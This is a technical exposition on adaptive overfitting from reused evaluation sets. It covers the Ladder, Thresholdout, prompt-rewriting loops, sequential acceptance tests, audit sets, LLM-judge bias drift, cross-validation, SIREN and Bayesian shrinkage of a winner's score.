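If a developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any score, using one set for all of them costs little. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality. For one fixed candidate scored on n items, the chance that the score misses true quality by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). With K candidates, the chance that at least one of them misses by that much is at most K times as large. Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

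ε = √(ln(40K)/(2n)).

For 100 candidates and 1,000 items, ε is 0.064, so with 95% confidence all 100 scores lie within 6.4 points of their true values. With 1,000 candidates, the margin grows only to 7.3 points.

The argument fails when earlier scores shape later candidates. The hundredth candidate then depends on the previous 99 scores, so a guarantee has to cover every model the developer might have built after any sequence of those scores. A score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so there are about 10^297 possible sequences. Using that number in place of K in the formula gives a margin of 59 points, which is too wide to be useful.

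Blum and Hardt show with a simple attack that the danger is real. The hidden labels are coin flips, and the attacker

1. submits many random lists of labels,
2. keeps the lists that score at least 50%,
3. submits the majority vote of the lists that remain.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The final submission's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount of order √(K/n), where K is now the number of rounds. For 100 rounds and 1,000 items, √(K/n) is 0.32, so the worst-case error is on the order of 30 points. This is only a rough estimate because Blum and Hardt do not give the constant in front of the square root. Working through their attack for 1,000 items gives errors that are smaller at first but grow quickly. The table compares these errors, in percentage points, with those for candidates fixed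 in advance.

| Rounds | 95% margin, candidates fixed in advance | Average inflation of the best random list | Average inflation of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 400 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 21 |

A developer who tries many small changes and combines all those that raised the score is, without intending to, doing much the same thing as someone attacking the test set. Rounding the scores does not prevent this unless the rounding is very coarse, since the attack still works if the reported scores are within 1/√n of the exact ones, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items, that is 3.2 percentage points.

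The margin grows with the number of possible score sequences, so a better defence is to reveal less. If the developer learned only whether each of the 100 candidates passed or failed some test, the margin would shrink from 59 points to 19. If the developer also got no more results after the fifth pass, it would shrink to 11. Dwork and colleagues, and Blum and Hardt, built methods on this principle.

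### The reusable holdout

The method of Dwork and colleagues, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and a locked holdout set. The developer also has an open set, which in their description is the training set, though any other set that gives a first estimate will do. For each candidate, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the open set and on the locked set.
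2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the open score. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the locked score with some random noise added, and reduces a budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds a little noise to the threshold. All this noise is meant to keep any single locked item from noticeably affecting the answers. This property, called differential privacy, limits how much later candidates can adapt to those items.

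Suppose a checkpoint scores 78% on the open set and 77% on the locked one, and the developer sees 78%. A later checkpoint scores 84% on the open set and 75% on the locked one, so the developer sees a number close to 75% and uses up one unit of budget. Candidates that have not overfitted the open set use almost none of the budget, so the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the locked set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

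In the simulation with random labels, the method prevented the overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by no more than the four-point threshold. That simulation used 10,000 holdout items and less noise than the proof requires. For 100 candidates, an error of at most ten points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.4 million locked items. Someone with a few hundred prompts can still limit how often they reveal the locked score, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply at that size.

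### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, in which participants submit predictions repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows each participant's best score. The Ladder records the best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the participant sees the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the participant sees the old score again and learns only that the submission was not clearly better.

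This works because the record can improve only a limited number of times. With a step of ten points, it can rise about ten times between 0 and 100%, however many submissions arrive, so far fewer sequences of feedback are possible than with exact scores. The resulting bound on the error in the best score is of order (log(Kn)/n)^(1/3), which barely grows with the number of rounds K. The bound is still loose for small evaluation sets. With 1,000 items and the best choice of step, it is about 33 points after 100 rounds and 38 points after 10,000.

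A fixed step is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version without one. It compares the new submission with the current best item by item and accepts it if the lead exceeds one standard error of the paired difference, roughly a 15% significance level. In the illustration with 200 prompts, where two typical candidates disagree on 21% of them, that standard error is 3.2 points. If the record is 70%, a candidate at 72% leaves it unchanged, and one at 75% raises it to 75%. This version is a heuristic because the significance test assumes that the candidate does not depend on the items.

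Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder with a stronger form of their attack on 4,000 labels. The usual leaderboard of Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected for the best of that many random submissions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the two leaderboards were almost the same.

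The guarantee applies to each account, so it weakens when many people share the set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Five researchers who keep separate records on a shared set and then pool what they learned are in a similar position to one participant with five accounts. Neither the Ladder nor Thresholdout helps if the researchers can read the answers to the locked items, because both methods limit only the scores that researchers see.

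### Kaggle and ImageNet

Two studies from 2019 found surprisingly little overfitting from test-set reuse in practice. Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Participants had repeatedly checked their progress on one test set, which determined the public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found "little evidence of substantial overfitting". Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models that had done better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to reuse.

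Of the several plausible explanations, some apply better than others to a developer with a small selection set. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts often check only whether their latest model is well above their previous best, and so unintentionally behave like the Ladder. But an automated loop usually keeps any improvement, however small, and may also analyze the failures.

Similarity between models also limits overfitting, because their shared errors cancel when they are compared. Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 submissions in the photo contest tended to get the same items wrong, as neighbouring checkpoints of one run do. Instructions that a model keeps rewriting differ more. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a rewrite changed the result on roughly 3 to 20% of the items.

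The size of the test set probably matters most. The photo contest had 3,600 public test items, on which a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The standard error rises to 3.2 points on 200 prompts and 11.5 on 16, so selecting the best score in each round can pick up far more noise. Kaggle participants also knew that a second test set would decide the final ranking, so they had reason to distrust small gains on the first. A team choosing its own checkpoints has that incentive only if it sets aside a second test set.

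### Loops in which models rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang's loops, published in October 2026, cover the conditions missing from the Kaggle data. In each generation, the model saw its current instruction (the incumbent) and four items it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The best of these replaced the incumbent if it scored higher. Most runs lasted 20 generations. True accuracy below means accuracy on the 600 items not used for selection.

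In their first runs, they drew the four failures from the selection set, so enlarging that set changed both the scoring and the information the model received. For the main study, they drew the failures from a separate pool of 256 items and wrote down their hypotheses before launching any of the 336 runs. The main settings used Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on TREC, GSM8K and Banking77 (customers' banking queries), with eight seeds each.

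Loops that selected on 16 items finished with scores 13 to 20 points too high, while the excess was only 1 to 5 points for loops that used 256. With 16 items, the average inflation grew from 7.6 points in the first three generations to 13.6 in generations 11 to 20. On Banking77, the loops' scores rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The larger set raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's true gain on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but on GSM8K no version of the loop had a true gain above 3.1 points.

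The same thing happened with two published prompt optimizers, which search automatically for better instructions. GEPA rewrites instructions by having a model reflect on failures, then returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and uses a statistical model to decide which to score next. The table gives average gains over the starting instruction, in percentage points. The "claimed" gains were measured on the items used for selection, and the "true" gains on the 600 unseen items. Runs marked "good start" began from an instruction that an earlier run had improved.

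| Method and task | Claimed, 16 items | True, 16 items | Claimed, 256 items | True, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, TREC, good start | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Rewriting loop, TREC, good start | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |

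With 16 items, GEPA's claimed gain on TREC was twice its true gain, but the true gain was about the same as with 256 items. The first three GEPA rows compare runs with the same number of scored answers, so a smaller set lets the optimizer try many more instructions. When Hu and Tang extended the comparison to 2,250 scored answers, GEPA had collected 91 candidates with 16 items and 9 with 256, and its true gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points. The extra search roughly made up for the noisier choices. MIPROv2 scored much the same list of instructions with either set size, so the larger set improved its choice among them and nearly doubled its true gain on TREC.

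These figures describe the scores that the optimizers use for selection. GEPA's developers reported their results on separate test sets, so the table does not contradict those results.

### A lucky incumbent

Reuse can also make a loop reject real improvements. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 70%, but it scores 80% because it happens to suit the selection items. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 74% that does not share this luck will score about 74% on average, so the loop will probably reject it. Every later candidate has to beat the same inflated score, an effect Hu and Tang call lock-in.

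Their data fit this account but don't prove it. When a loop with 16 items accepted a rewrite in the first generation, the measured gain overstated the true gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the 9.0 that a version of the normal selection model predicted. When a change replaced an already selected incumbent, the overstatement was 5.2 points, while the same model predicted 9.7. We would expect this smaller figure if the incumbent's own luck was cancelling part of the challenger's.

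It is less clear that lock-in does much harm. In one group of runs, 61% of first-generation rewrites scored better than the incumbent, but only 1.7% did in generations 11 to 20. True improvements of more than 1.8 points, about the smallest detectable with 600 items, became rare at nearly the same rate, falling from 32% of rewrites to 2.3%. Another 14% of the late rewrites had measured true gains between zero and 1.8 points, which may be real gains that the loop missed or noise.

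Drawing a new selection set in every generation removes the lucky threshold that rewrites must beat. When Hu and Tang tried this on TREC with 64 items, the true gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. The loop accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16, and 39% of them were harmful instead of 25%. Most rewrites after the first make the instruction worse, so an incumbent that is hard to beat protects the loop from accepting bad ones. The result is weak evidence against fresh data in general, because it comes from one setting with three seeds and the loops with fresh sets also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

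### Testing each change before accepting it

One way to keep a loop from accepting noise is to demand stronger evidence for each change. Shawn (2026) proposes such a test in *PACE*. It compares a candidate with the incumbent on the same items, one at a time, and ignores items on which both are right or both are wrong. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on the candidate at each item that counts. If the candidate is right and the incumbent wrong, the wealth grows by half, and in the opposite case it halves. The loop accepts the candidate when the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

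If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and a player who starts with 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So the chance of accepting such a candidate is at most 5%, even though the test may stop at any time. Each win multiplies the player's total by 1.5, so eight wins without a loss are enough (1.5 to the eighth power is 25.6), but with one loss, ten wins are needed.

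The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to a whole run, so a loop that tests 100 worthless candidates may accept five of them on average. The limit also assumes that the candidate has no special advantage on the evaluation items, which may be false if the loop wrote the candidate after many rounds on the same set. Shawn treats the effect of reuse over a run as an empirical question.

Shawn tested the rule on small Qwen models that revised their instructions using 40 reused items, and checked each accepted change on 120 others. In one experiment the starting instruction contained a deliberately harmful sentence, and removing it gave a large real gain. Greedy loops, which keep any change that scores better, accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these brought no improvement on the 120 items. The betting test accepted only the one real improvement. The 1.5-billion-parameter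 model gained 57 points under both rules. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points under the betting test and 54 under greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much across the five seeds that the difference may be due to chance.

In another experiment there was no large improvement to find, and the models sampled their answers at random, which made the scores noisier. Greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, and the larger ones lost less or nothing. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run and left accuracy roughly unchanged.

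Hu and Tang's whole runs give a less favourable picture of strict acceptance. They compared greedy loops with three rules:

- **A fixed significance test.** McNemar's test, which like the betting test uses only items on which the two instructions differ, accepted the best rewrite at the 5% level.
- **Select, then confirm.** The loop picked the best rewrite on one half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half.
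- **A calibrated gate.** The loop estimated each rewrite's true gain with the help of a separate pilot run and accepted the best one if the estimate was positive.

With 16 items, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average and the calibrated gate ended 2.1 points below, but neither difference was statistically clear. McNemar's test did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 and 12.3 points below greedy for the two models. On the other tasks, rewrites brought little real gain, so rejecting them lost almost nothing.

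The rules did help when Hu and Tang replayed single decisions, each on freshly drawn items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, while the calibrated gate raised it by 0.28. The advantage disappeared over whole runs that reused the same set. One likely reason is that the first rewrite of a crude instruction often brings a large gain, but a strict test on 16 items may reject that rewrite. Lock-in may also protect greedy loops from some of the bad changes a stricter rule would catch.

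Shawn's test fits this pattern. In the replayed decisions with 16 items, it gained 0.02 points per decision, because a change rarely has eight more wins than losses on so few items. In exploratory runs on TREC, Hu and Tang used a variant that adjusts the size of its bets. With 16 items, it accepted no changes and so gained nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points and greedy acceptance gained 17.8. Over three runs, the variant accepted three changes, none of them harmful, while greedy acceptance accepted 13. A developer who wants few changes and has a moderately large evaluation set gives up little by using such a test.

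The two studies disagree about how much greedy acceptance damages a model that has no room to improve. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline on Banking77 in their first runs, but not when they repeated the experiment with new seeds and new test items. Both studies support the narrower conclusion that greedy loops accept many changes that do not help.

### Auditing the result of a loop

None of the acceptance rules made the loop's own score trustworthy, so Hu and Tang recommend measuring the result separately. They scored only the starting instruction and the incumbent after 19 generations, using held-out items that played no part in selection. With 64 such items, this takes 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

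Hu and Tang tested the audit on 151 runs with 16 selection items, whose true gain averaged 6.2 points. The gains reported by the loops were 10.8 points too high on average, with a typical error (root mean square) of 15.5 points. An audit of 64 items removed the bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Because that error is nearly as large as the average gain, a single audit of this size can show that a claimed gain of 25 points is false, but not whether a gain of 4 points is real. With 128 audit items the error fell to 4.4 points, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points takes a few hundred items.

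The benefit of an audit set depends on how noisy the selection set was. When loops used 256 selection items, their own scores had a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.7 for the 64-item audit. The loops' scores were 1.8 points too high on average, but the audit's extra noise outweighed that bias. A developer with a large selection set therefore needs an audit set of similar size. The audit stays unbiased only while its results do not influence the next candidate. If the developer resumes the loop because the audit was disappointing and then scores the new winner on the same 64 items, the audit set becomes a second selection set.

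### Why new prompts do not reset a judge

Drawing new prompts removes the effect of lucky scores on the old ones, but it doesn't remove an LLM judge's bias, which accumulates over many rounds. If the judge favours long answers, each round is more likely to select candidates that write them, and the next round starts from those candidates.

In an invented example, a developer makes four variants of the current model each round and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The variants' true quality has a standard deviation of one point, and the judge's bias towards them varies independently by the same amount. Each round uses enough fresh prompts to remove sampling noise. The winner's judged score is on average 1.03 × √2, or 1.46, points above the average variant's, half of it from quality and half from bias. If the variants match the model they came from, on average, in both quality and judge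 bias, ten rounds raise the judged score by 14.6 points and true quality by 7.3. Scoring the final model on new prompts with the same judge would still show the 14.6-point gain.

The drift gets worse as real improvements run out. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.3 points while that of the judge's bias stays at one point, each round still adds about 1.1 points to the judged score but less than 0.1 to quality. The developer sees steady progress and has no reason to stop. Quality can fall if the features that raise the judge's score make answers worse beyond some point, as when answers become too long.

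This drift follows from how selection works, but the loop experiments described here did not measure it. Hu and Tang, and separately Shawn, graded answers against known correct ones, so their results concern luck on particular items. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments with a fixed proxy, in which the gold score eventually fell. Their reinforcement learning optimized much harder against the reward model than a developer does by comparing a few variants per round, so the drift is probably slower when a developer selects by hand.

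Statistical safeguards do not correct the judge's biases either. A betting test that uses the judge's verdicts would accept a candidate that the judge prefers for bad reasons, and a locked set scored by the same judge would give the same result as the open one. The audit has to use something other than the judge, such as human ratings of the starting and current models on the same prompts. Replacing the judge partway through also limits how far candidates can adapt to any one judge, if the new judge has different biases. The developer then has to score the incumbent again with the new judge, since scores from different judges are not comparable.

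## Splitting the evaluation data between choosing and reporting

An audit on separate items also works for a single choice among finished candidates. The audit items usually come from the pool the developer would otherwise use to choose, so they have to decide how many to set aside.

### The procedure

1. Fix the list of candidates, including the default, and the rule for choosing among them.
2. Divide the items at random into a selection set and a fresh set before anyone sees a score.
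3. Score every candidate on the selection set and apply the rule.
4. Freeze the choice by recording which candidate won.
5. Score the winner once on the fresh set, along with the default if the report will compare the two.
6. Report the fresh score with its standard error, whether or not it is disappointing.

The fresh score is unbiased because the choice didn't depend on the fresh items. Even if the winner was very lucky on the selection set, the error in its fresh score is zero on average.

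Prompts about the same document should all go into the same set, or some of the winner's luck will carry over to the fresh set. Neither set should contain training examples. Sauer and colleagues describe choosing by training error as a more extreme and direct form of overtuning.

### Dividing 1,000 prompts

Suppose the developer in the running example has 1,000 prompts for the 20 candidates. The real spread is still 1.5 points, accuracy is about 70%, and errors are independent. The table shows, in percentage points, the winner's average true lead over the average candidate and the error in its reported score. The typical error is the root mean square error, which equals the standard error when there is no inflation.

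| Prompts for choosing | Prompts for reporting | True lead | Inflation of the report | Typical error of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | the same 1,000 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 800 | 200 | 1.9 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 500 | 1.65 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 200 | 800 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.6 |

Setting aside 200 prompts for reporting lowers quality by only 0.1 points, but the reported score has a 95% interval of more than six points on either side. An even split lowers quality by about 0.35 points and gives an interval of four points on either side.

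The inflated score from all 1,000 prompts has a smaller typical error than the unbiased score from 200. But the inflated score is nearly always too high, and the usual standard error doesn't account for this. Combining reports on several models also averages out the errors in unbiased scores, but not the inflation.

If nobody will rely on the reported score, the developer should use every prompt for choosing. If the score will decide whether to release the model or will appear next to a competitor's, an even split is reasonable. The developer can also split evenly, record the chosen model's score on the held-out half, and then choose again using all 1,000 prompts. The recorded score then describes a model chosen on 500 prompts, which is on average about 0.35 points worse than one chosen on 1,000.

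### How many items a comparison needs

A developer often wants to show that the winner beats the default. When both models answer the same n fresh prompts, the paired variance given earlier makes the standard error of the measured gap √((d − Δ²)/n), where d is the share of prompts on which they disagree and Δ is the true gap. A two-sided 5% test requires a measured gap of 1.96 standard errors. To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives

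n = 7.85 × (d − Δ²)/Δ².

The table gives the formula's results for two models that disagree on 10% of prompts and for two that disagree on 21%, which is typical for a pair of models with 70% accuracy.

| True gap | Prompts needed, 10% disagreement | Prompts needed, 21% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 650 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,800 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 16,500 |

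Most gains from selection are at the small end of this table. If the 20 candidates are scored on the same 500 selection prompts and disagree on 21% of them, the winner's true lead over the average candidate is about 2 points. A test on 500 fresh prompts would find this lead statistically significant only about one time in six. A developer should therefore expect a non-significant result even when selection has worked, and such a result does not show that the default is as good.

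The lead measured on the selection set is a bad basis for deciding how large the fresh set should be. With 200 shared prompts in the illustration, the winner appears to lead by 5.1 points, but its true lead averages 1.5. The number of prompts needed grows with the inverse square of the lead, so a developer who plans for 5.1 points will collect about an eleventh of the prompts needed.

### Rescoring a shortlist

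Scoring 20 candidates on 800 prompts takes 16,000 answers. A developer can instead score all 20 on 200 prompts, keep the best five, and score those on the other 600, which takes 7,000 answers. If the final choice uses the combined score on all 800 prompts, the winner's true lead is about 1.8 points by a rough calculation, compared with 1.9 for the full evaluation.

The small loss comes from good candidates that scored low by chance on the first 200 prompts. Keeping more candidates reduces this loss. Choosing by the new scores alone would waste the information in the old ones, unless the first round used a cheap judge and the second uses human ratings or something else the developer trusts more.

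A shortlist saves computing or rating time, but the reported score still needs a fresh set of prompts. The second round again selects the best of five noisy scores, so the winner's score is still inflated, even when calculated on the 600 new prompts alone.

### Using items for both purposes

Nested cross-validation uses every item for both choosing and reporting, but never for both in the same round. With five folds, the developer sets aside one fifth of the items, runs the entire selection on the rest, and scores the winner on the held-out fifth. After five rounds, each item has been held out once, and the developer reports the average of the five scores.

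With 20 finished checkpoints, this requires no extra training or evaluation, because the scores already exist and only the choice is repeated. It requires much more computation if the same data are also used to train the models. Tuning 20 settings with five inner folds and five outer folds takes 500 training runs, compared with 20 for a single split.

The rounds may pick different candidates, so the average describes the selection procedure rather than any one candidate. In the illustration, it estimates the result of choosing on 800 prompts, with a standard error between the 1.45 points of a 1,000-prompt score and the 3.2 of a 200-prompt score. This estimate is right only on average over many searches. If all five rounds pick the same candidate, the average is that candidate's score on all 1,000 prompts, including any luck that helped it win. The rounds are more likely to agree when one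 candidate has been very lucky, so the average tends to be too high when they agree and too low when they disagree. A developer who wants to know how good one particular model is needs items that were not used to choose it.

Repeated splitting is a looser version of the same idea. The developer randomly divides the items many times, each time choosing on one part and scoring on the other, then averages the results so that they don't depend on a single division. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared single and repeated splits on programming problems, choosing among sampling temperatures for one model and using 64 problems for reporting. Over 164 overlapping trials with the smaller search budget, single splits were only 0.12 points too high on average, but individual reports missed the reference value by 4.25 points. Repeated splits missed it by 1.91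 points. The reference value came from a different selection rule, so part of each miss comes from the difference between the rules.

The splits reuse the same problems, so their results are not independent. A hundred splits of 64 problems still contain only 64 problems, and the variation between splits doesn't measure how much the reported score would change on new problems.

### Reshuffling the split in a hyperparameter search

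Hyperparameter searches usually split the data into training and validation sets once and use that split for every setting. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024), Nagler, Schneider and colleagues instead drew a new split for each setting and found that the search often ended with a better model.

This is surprising, because scoring all candidates on the same items normally makes comparisons more precise. But in a hyperparameter search, similar settings tend to share errors, while distant settings may not. A single validation set can therefore make a whole region of mediocre settings look better than the region around the best one. If the data are divided again for each setting, every setting near the best gets its own chance of a lucky score, so the search is less likely to miss that region.

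Reshuffling also gives bad settings more chances of a lucky score. Nagler and colleagues' theory accounts for these effects and predicts that reshuffling helps when many settings are nearly as good as the best and errors are only weakly correlated between settings. Reshuffling hurts when errors are strongly correlated, because a fixed split then shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount and the best setting can still be identified. They found this pattern in simulations, with 10,000 searches for each combination of conditions.

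The theory also predicts that reshuffling helps a single holdout split more than five-fold cross-validation. If a fifth of the data is used for validation, two random validation sets share only about a fifth of their items, so reshuffling makes the errors nearly independent. Five-fold cross-validation scores every setting on every item, so redrawing the folds changes the errors very little.

The researchers tested this with random searches of 500 settings on tabular data, using four learning methods and between 500 and 5,000 examples for training and validation. They evaluated the chosen settings on 5,000 other examples. When they tuned for AUC, reshuffled single splits performed about as well as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which needs five times as many model fits. Two Bayesian search methods benefited too, and their advantage over random search shrank. Reshuffling usually hurt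 when the metric was log loss and the samples were small.

A developer with 20 finished checkpoints has little reason to copy this. Giving each checkpoint different prompts would lose the benefit of pairing, which raised the reliability from 0.18 to 0.30 in the illustration with 200 prompts. Independent errors also inflate the winner's score more, so a reshuffled search still needs a fresh set for reporting.

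Another proposal is to guide the search with validation scores and pick the final setting with an additional selection set. Nagler and colleagues report that Lévesque tested this in 2018 and found that it lowered overall performance, because the additional set left less data for training. Developers whose evaluation prompts would never have been training data lose less, but they still have fewer prompts for selection, as the 1,000-prompt example shows. Select-then-confirm, which Hu and Tang tried in their loops, has the same drawback. Sauer and colleagues conclude that overtuning has no commonly agreed solution.

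### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues developed SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN) to report the result of an automatic search for prompts or programs. It starts after the search has ended and works as follows:

1. The developer freezes the shortlist of candidates that the search kept and takes a pool of items that the search never used.
2. The developer divides the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
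3. Each candidate's score s on the scoring half determines its weight, which is proportional to exp(s/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scorers.
4. The held-out half gives each candidate a second score, and the weighted average of these scores is the result of the split.
5. The developer repeats this for ten random splits and averages the results.
6. To get a confidence interval, the developer calculates how much each item contributed to the final average, both directly through the held-out scores and indirectly by changing the weights. A bootstrap then multiplies these contributions (measured from their mean) by random normal numbers 2,000 times and records how much the total varies.

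The bootstrap takes little compute because it does not repeat the search. Each item appears in all ten splits, so the bootstrap treats it as one unit to avoid counting the splits as independent evidence.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They used 11 open-weight models, two search methods (random search and DSPy's MIPROv2) and four search budgets, which gave 176 combinations across the two subjects. They searched on 100 questions per subject and reported on 1,251 mathematics questions and 1,101 law questions. The table gives the average difference between each method's report and a reference value, in percentage points. The last row counts how often the report was on the correct side of the default's score, according to that reference.

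| Subject and search | Winner's own score | One split | Repeated splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |
| Correct side of the default (of 176) | 109 | 121 | 135 | 167 |

These figures make SIREN look much better than the alternatives, but the reference value comes from SIREN's own weighting rule, calculated from 100,000 random splits of the same scores. The other methods choose a single winner, so they score worse partly because they estimate a different quantity.

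The difference between the questions is large. Zhang and colleagues define scores as fractions between 0 and 1 and set τ to 1, so a candidate that scores ten points higher gets only about 11% more weight. The rule therefore picks almost at random from the shortlist. The reference is then close to the shortlist's average quality, so a winner that is truly better than the average candidate would look biased by this standard. If ten equally good prompts disagreed as often as typical pairs of models do, luck would inflate the best score on 1,251 questions by about 1.4 points, less than half of the 3.06 in the first row.

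Zhang and colleagues also compared each method's estimate with the value its own rule should deliver. By that measure, the winner's score and SIREN were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points, and both were on the correct side of the default in 165 of the 176 cases. Repeated splits had an average error of 0.56 points and single splits 1.28.

That comparison understates the inflation in the winner's score. It simulates fresh data by redrawing the same questions and treats each candidate's average over the full set as its true quality. The winner's score is the highest of those averages, so the comparison counts any luck in them as quality. Neither comparison measures the inflation relative to performance on new questions.

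A simulation with known true values gives clearer evidence. All candidates were equally good, and 500 items were available. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 50, the winner's average inflation rose from about zero to 4.29 points, and the share of ordinary 95% intervals around its score that contained the true value fell from 95.7% to 49.3%. With 50 candidates, every interval that missed the true value was entirely above it. The intervals were already wider than necessary but centered too high, so widening them further would have been a poor remedy. SIREN's intervals contained the true value 94.4% of the time with 50 candidates.

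SIREN's guarantee is conditional on the completed search and the frozen shortlist, so it covers the uncertainty from drawing new evaluation items but not from repeating the search with new development data. It is also a large-sample result that requires a smooth weighting rule. Always choosing the top scorer is not a smooth rule, and when candidates were nearly tied, intervals based on it contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time.

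Zhang and colleagues repeated a search on law questions with five development samples and two random seeds for each. SIREN's rule, applied to the shortlist of one fixed search, scored 0.47 points below the average of the single prompts that the repeated searches chose. The 95% interval, −2.98 to 1.89, is too wide to show that the two agree within a point. Over the repeated searches, the weighting rule also scored 0.8 points below the chosen prompts. A developer who plans to deploy the top scorer should therefore either use a plain fresh set or give SIREN a much lower temperature. At τ = 0.01, a two-point lead multiplies a candidate's weight by about seven, but a rule this sharp is closer to the abrupt choice that the guarantee excludes.

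### When a fresh set stops being fresh

A fresh set no longer gives an unbiased score once its result has changed a decision. Suppose the winner scores lower than expected on 200 fresh prompts, so the developer tests the runner-up on them too and keeps whichever scores higher. If the candidates are equally good and their results differ on 21% of prompts, the reported score will be about 1.3 points too high on average. The developer can add these 200 prompts to the selection set for the next choice, but needs new prompts for the next report.

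Publishing a score only when it passes a threshold can inflate reported scores in the same way, even with a single candidate. If a developer announces a model with a true accuracy of 72% only when it scores at least 72% on 200 fresh prompts, the announced scores will average about 74.5%. The developer can avoid this by recording the result of every fresh evaluation, including those that block a release.

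A judge's bias also remains when it scores new prompts, as in the earlier sweep of penalty coefficients. If the developer distrusts the judge, the fresh set needs human ratings or verified answers.

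## Shrinking scores towards what was expected beforehand

Scoring the winner on a fresh set of prompts gives an unbiased score but leaves fewer prompts for making the choice. A developer can also correct the winner's score by calculation, using what they knew about the candidates before scoring them. Bayesian statistics represents that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution for a candidate's true quality. Combining the prior with the score gives an updated distribution called the posterior, and its average is the posterior mean. Smith and Winkler recommend choosing the option with the highest posterior mean instead of the one with the highest estimate.

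### The corrected score

Suppose the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the score has noise with standard deviation e. The developer wants a weighted average of the score and the prior mean,

corrected score = w × score + (1 − w) × m,

that misses the true quality by as little as possible. The noise adds w²e² to the average squared error, and the real differences between candidates add (1 − w)²s². The total is smallest when w = s²/(s² + e²), which is the reliability. Therefore

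corrected score = prior mean + reliability × (score − prior mean).

If the prior and the noise are both normal, this is also the posterior mean.

In the illustration with 20 candidates and 200 prompts, the prior mean is 70%, the reliability is 0.18 and the winner scores 76.7% on average. Its 6.7-point lead over the prior mean shrinks to 1.2 points, so its corrected score is 71.2%. The posterior standard deviation is s√(1 − reliability), or about 1.4 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 68.5% to 74%.

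The prior has the same effect as adding imaginary prompts to the evaluation. A single right-or-wrong answer at 70% accuracy has a variance of 0.21, so a prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points counts as much as 0.21/0.015², or about 930 prompts. That is almost five times the 200 real prompts, so shrinking removes most of the winner's lead.

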